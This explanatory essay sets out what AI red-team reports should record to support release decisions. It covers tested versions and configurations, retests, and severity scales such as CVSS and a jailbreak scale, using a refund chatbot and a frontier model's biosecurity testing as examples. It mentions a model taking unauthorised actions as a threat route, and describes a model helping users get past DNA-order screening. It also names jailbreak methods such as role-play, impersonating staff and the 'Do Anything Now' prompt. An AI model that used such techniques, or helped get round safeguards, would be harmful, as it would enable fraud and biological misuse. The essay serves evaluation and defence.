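# What a red-team report must contain to justify a deployment decision

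## How a red-team finding becomes a release decision

An AI red team is a group of people, or a set of automated tools, that attacks an AI system with its owner's permission to find out how it fails. It might try to make a chatbot leak private data or explain how to commit a crime. If the system can act on its own, the team might try to make it do something nobody authorised. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. AI companies usually red-team a model before they release it, and somebody at the company then decides whether the release goes ahead.

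A benchmark tests every model on the same fixed list of prompts and scores the answers, so anyone can rank the models. A red team changes its attacks as it goes. If a request framed as a story gets further than a plain one, the team can spend the rest of the day on stories. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, lists this adaptability among the method's main advantages, but notes that it makes the results of two exercises hard to compare, even within one company. A benchmark also usually tests only the model, whereas Microsoft's testers, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), describe their job as imitating real attacks on complete systems.

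Red teams spend much of their time trying to get past safeguards, which are measures that serve to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that screen prompts and answers), access limits and monitoring. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so it is far more serious than a jailbreak that works for one question.

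Two older practices, penetration testing and security certification, also had to turn a list of successful attacks into a verdict on the thing attacked. Penetration testers are hired to break into a client's computer systems and report how they got in. A list of break-ins alone is of little use to the client, so the reports normally grade each one and give the evidence and a remedy. In security certification, a laboratory attacks a product such as a smart card, and a certification body decides whether to certify it. The decision depends on how much time, skill and equipment a successful attack needs, because an attacker with enough of all three can break almost any product.

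### Why "we found 12 problems" settles nothing

Suppose an online shop wants to release a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $150 without human approval. A red team attacks it for two weeks, and the shop's managers must then decide whether to release it based on a one-line report: "We found 12 problems."

The people deciding whether to release the agent cannot judge the risk from a count of 12 findings. All 12 might be replies that quoted last year's returns policy, which is embarrassing but costs little. Or 11 might be, while in the other a stranger persuaded the agent to refund someone else's order to the stranger's own card. The 12 could also be a single flaw that 12 testers each found separately. If the testers had an early version without the $150 limit, some of the problems may no longer exist. And if they spent the whole fortnight on rude language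 and never tested refunds, they may have missed the worst problem.

Red teams commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate of this kind depends not only on the model but also on how the testers attacked, what they scored as harm, which attackers they had in mind and how they sampled. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

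### The steps from attack to decision

Between the attack and the decision lie seven steps, and at each of them somebody draws an inference that may be wrong.

The work starts with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what skill and resources, and what harm they want to do. For the refund agent, the attacker could be a patient petty fraudster with a laptop and no inside knowledge. The shop assumes it has thought of the attackers who matter. If its threat model lists only dishonest customers, nobody will test what happens when a dishonest seller plants instructions in a product description that the agent reads. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the company's preparations for releasing a model with strong hacking ability, names two routes to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved.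 A threat model limited to malicious users would have missed the second route.

When a red team's attacks fail, the system may have resisted only those attackers working from those instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the instructions alone. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to one attacking model, which launched 22,500 attacks on five target models. Instructions that included examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that defined the harm explicitly with lower ones. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both had higher success rates than descriptions in between. The attacker was a language model, so the size of these effects may not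 carry over to human teams. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret red-team results without the instructions behind them. That seems right for failed attacks but too strong for a reproducible theft of $150, because the money is lost whatever the instructions were.

A successful attempt becomes a finding once the testers have documented it with the evidence someone else needs to reproduce and judge it. But what the testers flagged may not be a real failure. Sometimes the scoring is wrong. One developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had marked pictures of belly buttons as sexual content. Sometimes people disagree about what counts as a failure. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that draws on 26 interviews and three public red-teaming events, focuses on this disagreement. For example, if the agent refunds a late parcel for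 a customer who swore at it, the service manager may consider that good service while the finance manager considers it a loss.

Reproducing the result deals with the scoring errors but not the disagreements. Kaur calculates that if a testing procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the harm by 1/ε. With a false-alarm rate of one in 20, the odds rise twentyfold. This is strong evidence that the model can produce the harm, but it gives little indication of how often it will.

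Next, somebody grades the severity of the finding, or how much harm it makes possible. A rare failure can still be serious. If the refund trick works once in 50 tries, a fraudster who runs 500 chats a day collects ten refunds, worth up to $1,500, every day until somebody notices. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a flaw that appears only after a long exchange, of more than 20 turns for example, because ordinary users do not behave like that. But fraudsters do, and according to the same paper, bad actors may spend hours trying to get past a safeguard.

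The developer then makes a fix, by retraining the model, adding a filter or taking away one of the system's powers. A fix that stops the original attack may not stop variants of it, so a retest has to try both. If the shop's engineers block the fraudster's exact sentence, the fraudster will write another one. Ofcom cites a case from 2023 in which OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened the safeguards on ChatGPT-4 and Bard, but five months later NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, found the chatbots producing false narratives at the same rate as before. Majumdar and colleagues also want developers to verify that a fix has not introduced new problems, such as making the agent refuse every refund, which would pass the fraud retest but leave the agent useless to the shop.

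Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards and fixes, from problems nobody found as well as from findings still open. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses severe risks under Californian and European law, treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. If the shop fixes 11 of the 12 problems, its residual risk is the twelfth, plus any fix that only partly works, plus whatever two weeks of testing missed. A cap on total refunds per day would limit the loss from all of these, including the undiscovered flaws.

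The last step is risk acceptance, in which a named person or body records a decision to proceed despite the residual risk. That decision does not necessarily still cover the system months later. If a manager signs in June and the shop raises the refund limit to $1,000 in November, the June approval does not cover the changed system. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding.

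OpenAI followed most of these steps when preparing Astra. By September 2026 it had concluded that the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release, strengthened the safeguards, and reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that its defences still covered them. On the company's own jailbreak tests for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

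That is a large improvement, but 91.5% does not measure residual risk. The risk could be lower than the figure suggests because classifiers and monitoring back up the model's own refusals, or higher because an attacker does not pick prompts at random and will keep using whichever ones fall in the other 8.5%. While a new wave of red-teaming was still under way, OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It left the detailed test results for a later document.

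### The decisions a report can support

A report can support five kinds of decision:

- Release. The system goes to all its intended users in the form that the red team tested.
- Release with limits. Everyone gets the system with some powers reduced or removed. The shop might cut the refund limit to $20.
- Release to selected users. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers before anyone else.
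- Fix and retest. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company recounts how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access and built new tests from those failures.
- Hold. The system stays unreleased, possibly for good. Ofcom advises firms to keep this option open for cases where no added safeguard would protect users adequately.

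*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) proposes that company boards choose from a similar set of options: approve, approve with conditions, defer, redesign or reject. The board would also record which events should trigger a new review. Nobody has yet tested the proposal across organisations.

Different release decisions need different evidence. A single severe finding that others can reproduce may be enough to justify a hold. Release with limits requires evidence that the limits withstand attack, so if the release relies on a $20 cap, the red team must have tried to get around it. Release to selected users requires evidence that other people can't get in, so someone should have tried to gain access with a borrowed account.

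When the decision is to fix and retest, the retest is the step most likely to be skipped. Ofcom describes a fictional social media service whose red team sends 10,000 prompts to a new chatbot to try to elicit content that promotes eating disorders. The team finds that the chatbot is especially prone to producing distressing images and especially vulnerable to role-play prompts. Managers order new filters and delay the launch until they are in place. In the example, nobody attacks the chatbot again before launch, although the paper elsewhere recommends testing both before and after a developer adds safeguards.

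### Three documents for three kinds of reader

The internal report for decision-makers has to contain the unflattering details, including working attacks that would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two kinds of report. Capabilities Reports assess whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, while Safeguards Reports cover how the protections are designed and how their effectiveness is checked. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

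An outside tester does not make the release decision. The developer reads the tester's report, and so may anyone who wants to check the developer's own account. The report's value depends on the terms under which the tester worked. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduces four such testers (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and sets out protocols for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The tester's report should state terms like these too. Without them, a reader who finds no mention of refund fraud, for example, cannot know whether the tester looked and found nothing, never had access to the payment system, or agreed to leave the subject out.

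A system card is the developer's published account of a model's tests, safeguards and release assessment. Customers, researchers, journalists and officials normally read it after the release decision has been made, and it lets them hold the developer to account without giving attackers detailed instructions. OpenAI's card for *Deep research*, a tool that browses the web to compile reports, lists the risk areas the company asked outside red teamers to probe, among them personal information and dangerous advice. It also discloses that the testers got around some of the model's refusals with jailbreaks and tactics such as role-playing. Customers can learn from this that the refusals are fallible, but a manager deciding on the release would need to know which refusals failed, how harmful the resulting answers were, and whether the same tactics still worked after the fix.

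## What was tested: version, configuration, access and limits

Developers often change a model in the weeks before release, so a red team can spend most of its time attacking a version that no customer will use. Whoever decides on the release has to compare what the testers attacked with the launch candidate, the exact model and safeguard configuration proposed for release. If the two differ, someone has to work out which findings still hold. Both steps require a report that identifies the tested version precisely and states what access the testers had, how long they worked and what they could not try.

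### What penetration testers write down

Penetration testers have long kept records of this kind, partly because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime and a signed agreement about what they may attack is their defence.

Three documents contain most of the norms of penetration testing. All three predate today's language models, but most of what they require also applies to testing them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-115, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, in September 2008, and it is still in its first edition. Practitioners wrote the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) a few years later, and it is still at version 1.0, although its website has long promised a second version. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for businesses that handle payment cards, issued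 version 1.1 of its *Penetration Testing Guidance* in September 2017. That guidance covers an older edition of the council's card rules, which had reached version 4.0.1 by June 2024.

Before the test, the client and the testers agree on the scope, which lists the systems the testers may attack and those they must leave alone. They also agree on rules of engagement, which specify the hours, techniques and source addresses the testers may use, and whom to phone if something breaks. Under NIST's guide, these rules authorize the testers to carry out the listed activities without asking for permission each time. The guide's template for the rules includes assumptions and limitations, the schedule, and the names of the staff involved.

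The final report should also state the scope and the rules, because a lack of findings about a payment server isn't evidence that it is secure if the client put it off limits. The PCI guidance includes a sample report outline with separate statements of scope, methodology and limitations. A limitation could be that the testers had to stop each day at 6 a.m., or that the client gave them a working login three days late.

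A finding needs more evidence than a statement such as "We reached the customer database." The client's engineers need the request the testers sent, the account they used, the response and the time, so they can look for the same attack in their own logs. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) splits the report into a summary for managers and a technical part for the people who will repair the system.

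Version 4.0.1 of the card rules requires a business to correct the exploitable weaknesses that a penetration test finds, then repeat the testing to verify the corrections. The business must also commission a new test at least once a year and after any significant change to its systems. The 2017 guidance adds that if repairs take too long, a simple retest may no longer be enough because the rest of the system has changed in the meantime, which can happen within days for AI products.

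### What an AI report has to add

The name of an AI product may not identify which version of the model was tested. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave some ChatGPT subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while people who used the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, stayed on the old version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, calls them the July and August versions. A red-team finding about "GPT-5.6 Sol" from that autumn could concern either. The report should therefore name the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's internal numbers at one point in its development.

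Even a developer's scores for its own older models can change. The comparison scores for earlier models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) come from the latest versions of those models, and OpenAI warns that these scores may differ slightly from the ones it published at launch.

A model's configuration includes its system prompt as well as its checkpoint. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI used to test and release its models with extra instructions to stop them from overwriting users' files, but for GPT-5.6 it trained that caution into the model instead. Anyone who attacked an earlier model without those instructions was testing a configuration that OpenAI's customers did not use. GPT-5.6 still receives standing instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, for example before a financial transaction.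 OpenAI can update this policy quickly, which is an advantage, as OpenAI says, but it also means that the product's behaviour can change overnight while the checkpoint stays the same.

Safeguards can vary between users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained that model so that it can be more cautious with users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. A red team that has spent a week sending alarming requests from one account may well be testing stricter safeguards than a criminal with a new account would face. So the report should state what kind of account the testers used and whether the developer had flagged or exempted it.

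Tools matter for the same reason. A refund agent that can only talk about refunds will make less expensive mistakes than one connected to the payment system.

The report should also describe what the testers could see. A tester who sees only the model's replies may not know whether the model refused a request or a classifier blocked it. With access to the logs, the tester could tell the two apart and attack the weaker one. Evaluators inside a laboratory may see even more.

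A red-team report should state how much effort went into the testing, which is easy to record and makes the results easier to use. OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one Nvidia A100 chip. A small outside team with a week and a normal account cannot search nearly as far. If both reported finding no universal jailbreak, the reader would need to know which had run the longer search. The report should also state how much thinking the model did before answering, because scores change with it. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6's results as a curve for this reason.

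Finally, the developer may have helped the testers with elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. SecureBio, which independently tests AI models for biological risks, discloses in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI suggested elicitation methods but that SecureBio chose its own. Both facts are useful because outside testers may underestimate what a model can do if they get no help, and may test only what the developer has already tested if they get too much.

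*What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators also state why they developed a test, what risk it addresses and which contexts the results apply to. This can stop readers from using a result for the wrong purpose, such as judging the risk of fraud from a test of whether the refund agent is polite to angry customers.

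None of this has to take up much space. SecureBio covered the essentials for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, in three sentences: it had tested two pre-release checkpoints between 2 and 9 April 2026, and the biological content filter had been off the whole time. For the shop's refund agent, the record might read:

> Four testers with ordinary customer accounts spent a total of 80 hours, between 6 and 17 May, testing the 3 May checkpoint with system prompt version 14. The refund tool was connected to a copy of the payment system, with the $150 limit active and the fraud filter off. The testers had no access to logs, and seller accounts were out of scope.

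From the last sentence, a manager can see at once that nobody tested what a dishonest seller could do.

### AEF-1 and STREAM

AI testers have begun to write their own norms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems, has a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). It deals mainly with the terms on which an outside tester works.

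SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It tests versions as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if somebody got around the safeguards. For each evaluation, it discloses which configurations it had and when. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so in the public report, along with the likely effect on its judgment of the risk.

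To protect its independence, SecureBio discloses who paid for the work and accepts no money that depends on the results. Developers may read a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result for making the model look bad. When SecureBio withholds dangerous information, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* explains that AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find.

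These rules are sensible, although SecureBio is reviewing its own compliance with a standard it helped write. The rule on insufficient access is probably the most useful to a decision-maker, who might otherwise assume that a short report means the testers found no problems.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of a model's dangerous abilities, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard is meant to let outsiders see what the tests measure, how the developer ran them and how the results informed its decisions. A report that follows it states, among other things, which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active and what the testers did to elicit the model's best performance.

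Developers were far from meeting this standard in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports with the standard, counting partly met criteria as met. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any evaluation, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. The reports were weak on elicitation conditions, which readers need to tell whether a model lacks a capability or testers didn't try hard enough to elicit it.

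Neither standard replaces the older norms. STREAM suits tests that end in a score, but a red team mainly produces individual findings. For each finding, the reader still needs the steps to reproduce the attack and the result of the retest, as a penetration tester would supply.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026 shows why the configuration matters. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October, and SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. It then received updated launch-candidate configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

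One of the tests concerned companies that make DNA to order. These companies screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and the benchmark measures whether an AI agent can help a customer get past the screening. SecureBio ran it on several variants of the model:

| Configuration | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards ("railfree") | 0% |
| Biological classifiers off, first variant | 2.1% |
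| Biological classifiers off, updated variant | 100% |
| Full production safeguards, three configurations | 100% |

With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every such request, but the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none. SecureBio told OpenAI about this in its interim report, and OpenAI supplied the updated variant, which refused every request. In the configurations with production safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request throughout.

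In some of the 97.9% of cases where the model did not refuse, it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but points out that a user might then apply the same help to a dangerous sequence. A report that recorded only whether the model refused would have omitted this behaviour.

SecureBio describes all the variants as sharing the same underlying checkpoint. So a report that identified the model only by checkpoint could correctly have given its refusal rate as either 2.1% or 100%. A decision-maker would also want to know what OpenAI changed between the two variants. If the new refusals depend on an added instruction, for example, somebody could accidentally remove that instruction in a later update.

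### Why test with the classifiers off

OpenAI planned to release the model with its classifiers on, and in that configuration it refused everything. A manager could reasonably object that the 2.1% figure for the first variant describes a configuration OpenAI did not plan to release.

SecureBio gives two reasons for caring about the configuration with the classifiers off. An attacker might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted users. In the second case, that configuration is the product those users get, and anyone who steals one of their accounts gets it too.

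Some invented numbers illustrate the first case. Suppose the classifiers miss one harmful request in 200 and an attacker sends 10,000, so 50 get through. A model that refuses 2.1% of those answers about 49, while a model that refuses all of them answers none. Yet in a test with only a few dozen requests, both products would probably score 100%. Testing only the complete product can therefore miss the loss of an entire layer of protection, as it would have here.

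The calculation assumes that a request that fools the classifiers is no more likely than any other to fool the model. This is optimistic because a skilled attacker would look for one that fools both.

Penetration testers face a similar problem when a company's security staff notice them and block their connection, which PTES calls shunning. Blocking is part of the exercise if the client wants to know how well its staff respond to an attack, but the staff should let the testers through if the client wants to know whether its servers are secure. PTES leaves the choice to the client and the testers, who should settle it beforehand.

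Testing the railfree variant also shows how much harm the model could do if every biological safeguard failed. The variant scored 69.8% on the screening-evasion benchmark, slightly below the railfree GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%, so the safeguards were restricting a real ability. If the variant had scored close to zero, the missing refusals would have mattered much less.

Readers can also easily overestimate a product's risk from tests run without its full safeguards. The first variant with the classifiers off scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excludes refused questions from this score and warns that the score describes the questions the model answered, not the help available to users under production safeguards. OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests for GPT-5.6 without the full set of production safeguards, and it similarly presents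 the results as a measure of one layer of protection. A headline or release memo that gave such a figure as the product's failure rate would be wrong.

### When a newer version is easier to jailbreak

A new version of a product can be less secure than the old one, though people tend to expect otherwise. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6.2 Astra, released 11 weeks later, was less secure than GPT-6 Astra.

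OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the release. In the card's opening list of main points, OpenAI reports that it had observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance". In response, it adjusted the refusal boundaries (the line between requests a model answers and those it declines) of both GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol for high-risk requests. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the list with his comments in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with reporting the problem plainly and considers it partly mitigated.

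"Partly" seems fair, because moving the boundary is different from resisting jailbreaks. Suppose the shop's refund agent has a rule against refunds without a receipt, but gives one when a customer pretends to be a member of staff. If the shop tightened the rule so that the agent also declined any refund above $50, fraudsters would make less money, but pretending to be staff would work as well as before. To judge the change to GPT-6.2, a decision-maker would need to know how the same jailbreaks performed before and after it, and how many legitimate requests the models now decline. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.6 card that its stricter cyber safeguards can create friction for harmless users.

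Any test that OpenAI or an outside team ran before the adjustment used a configuration that later stopped being the launch candidate. Some of the results would surely still hold, but someone has to explain which ones and why.

Repeating every test after every change would be impractical, and the card rules call for a new penetration test after a *significant* change, not after every change. Deciding which changes are significant is difficult, and similar ability is evidently a poor guide to whether safeguards are similar. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities compared with earlier models, and no distinct jump. Judged by ability alone, the new model would have seemed close enough to its predecessor to skip a retest of its refusals, but these had fallen from 100% to 2.1%.

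Differences can also be limited to one kind of request or one model in a family. On OpenAI's difficult test prompts about gore, GPT-5.5 avoided disallowed content 80% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 70.8%, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the GPT-5.6 models, 58.5%. In most other categories the new models did about as well as the old one, so an average over all categories would have hidden most of the drop.

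Old results are still useful. Attacks that worked on the last version are the obvious ones to try first on the next. Attacks that failed are also worth retrying, but people are more likely to skip them. The screening-evasion requests, for example, had failed before GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Retesting the fix

A retest should use the configuration proposed for release. Testers can start with the original attack. If it still works, the fix has failed and the retest is over. Otherwise, they try variants of it.

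For the refund agent, a variant might use different wording or another language, spread the request over a longer conversation, or come through a product review instead of the chat window. The number of variants needed depends on how much of the attack space the testers mean to cover.

A developer that has seen every variant of an attack can block those variants without fixing the underlying flaw. Transluce commits to giving developers specific, reproducible examples of a flaw, but it may hold back some of the attack texts to check whether the developer has fixed the broader problem. Suppose a red team has 20 phrasings that each obtain a fraudulent refund, and it gives 12 to the shop's engineers and keeps eight. After the fix, none of the 12 works. If six of the eight still do, the engineers have blocked particular phrasings and left the flaw in place. If none of the eight works, the fix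 probably covers more than the examples the engineers saw.

This differs from usual practice in penetration testing, where the client pays for the findings and expects all of them. Engineers may also find it harder to repair a flaw with fewer examples. The testers can hand over the remaining texts after the retest, but will then need new ones for the next version. SecureBio protects its benchmarks in a similar way. It keeps some tasks entirely private, and it reports results as summary statistics so that developers cannot tune a model to particular tasks.

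OpenAI reran old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, which could show whether an old weakness had come back. It also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attacking systems, which could find weaknesses that earlier tests had not covered.

The updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra needs the same treatment. Its 100% refusal rate shows that OpenAI fixed the behaviour on SecureBio's benchmark. But SecureBio wanted the model to refuse by itself partly because somebody might jailbreak the classifiers, and a person who can do that will try to jailbreak the model as well. The most important evidence for this purpose is therefore how the updated variant responds to the same requests inside a jailbreak. OpenAI had just seen the model's jailbreak resistance decline, so it would be unwise to assume that the updated variant would still refuse.

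Retests also need time. OpenAI took a week to produce new configurations after SecureBio's preliminary findings, and SecureBio's final report arrived four days before the release. If that report had contained another problem that took a week to fix, OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch or go ahead with a fix that nobody outside the company had tested.

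## How severe each finding is

Managers also need to know how severe each finding is, but labels such as "high" and "critical" don't help much if two testers mean different things by them. Security engineers have worked on this problem for about two decades. Their standard method for grading software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), is the model for newer scales that grade jailbreaks.

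### How CVSS scores a software flaw

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, owns CVSS and released version 4.0 in November 2023. Scores run from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are low, up to 6.9 medium, up to 8.9 high, and above that critical. To score a vulnerability, an assessor picks a value for each metric in a fixed set, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) divides into four groups.

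The Base group covers the properties of the flaw that stay the same over time and in every organisation that runs the software. Five of its metrics rate how difficult the attack is, including whether the attacker can attack over the internet, needs a login, or needs a victim to click on something. The other six rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, with three for the flawed system and three for any other systems. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, an overview from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists this separation among the main changes since version 3.1.

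The Threat group records whether attackers are using the flaw, whether somebody has published a working demonstration, or neither. An organisation uses the Environmental group to adapt the score to its own circumstances, since a flaw that takes a computer offline matters more if the computer runs a hospital ward than if it displays a canteen menu. The Supplemental group records further facts, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack, but doesn't change the score.

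Many assessors fill in only the Base metrics. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the missing threat and environmental values then default to the ones that give the highest severity. The result is a worst-case score, which information about the threat can lower but not raise.

Version 4 also dropped the formula that earlier versions used to combine the metrics. FIRST sorted the roughly 15 million possible combinations into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and derived the scores from the resulting order. The sorting uses three levels of damage to other systems, for example. The highest is for flaws that could affect people's safety, according to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*.

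### Severity and risk

NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's vulnerability database, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Severity describes how easily somebody could exploit a flaw and how much damage that could do. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what a particular organisation would lose. If the online shop has the same flaw in its payment server and in a test server full of invented orders, both get the same Base score, but only the flaw in the payment server should worry the managers.

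FIRST expects the users of the software to supply the missing context, since only they know it, but they often don't. The security company Rapid7 (2023) attributes this partly to the time and staff that the optional metrics require, which organisations may prefer to use elsewhere. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than fixing them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS.

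The same is likely to happen to jailbreak scores if nobody adds the context. Resilient Cyber points out that one technique can work equally well on a customer-service chatbot and on a model that controls a company's production servers, with very different consequences. A red-team report should therefore give the severity of the finding and describe the deployment separately, so a manager can work out the risk from both.

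### Where a jailbreak does not fit

CVSS suits some AI findings quite well. If a stranger gets the refund agent to read out another customer's address, that is a loss of confidentiality, and if the agent refunds the wrong order, that is a loss of integrity. A tester can score both much as they would score flaws in an ordinary website.

The metrics fit much worse when an attacker uses the AI system to harm somebody else. Suppose a jailbroken chatbot teaches a criminal how to break into a hospital's network. The chatbot has leaked no private data, its records are intact, and it is still online, so all three kinds of damage to the flawed system are rated "none". The metrics for damage to other systems fit only slightly better, because the tester can't know which hospital the criminal will choose or whether the attack will work.

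Treating a flaw's basic qualities as fixed also causes problems, because a jailbreak's usefulness to an attacker depends on what else the attacker can use, and that changes whenever a rival developer releases a model. A software flaw usually works every time under the same conditions, but the same jailbreak prompt may work only once in 50 tries, which makes its severity harder to rate.

A software flaw is also normally a single defect that a patch can remove, whereas a jailbreak is a technique, and a universal one can unlock thousands of answers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days that people could add to almost any forbidden request to get an answer. A developer can block such a prompt, but Resilient Cyber expects that some jailbreaks will always work.

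### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July 2026, after US export controls had briefly forced it to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5. It is developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

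An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
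- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted tester is keeping confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill, the first at hacking and the second at prompting a language model. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week to operate but produces attacks that would impress a professional hacker scores high on capability gain and low on ease. If the model instead produces 50 supposed attacks and only two work, the capability gain is lower, because the attacker needs hacking expertise to pick out those two.

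The assessor starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and scoring ends. Without this rule, a prompt would earn points for being well known and easy to use even if it produced only information an attacker could find in a textbook.

If the gain is above zero, the assessors add up the four scores and use a table to convert the sum into a level. They may raise this level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's possible reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse in combination with another open finding.

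*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless database attack of the sort that common tutorials teach is CJS-0.

### The same flaw at two dates

Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. In another set of examples, Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw, either that month or today.

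In the 2021 version, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have given an attacker something new, so its capability gain is above zero and the scoring continues. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
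| CVSS Base score of Log4Shell | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Other tools that find it | None, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain of the jailbreak | Above zero | Zero |
| CJS level of the jailbreak | Above CJS-0 | CJS-0 |

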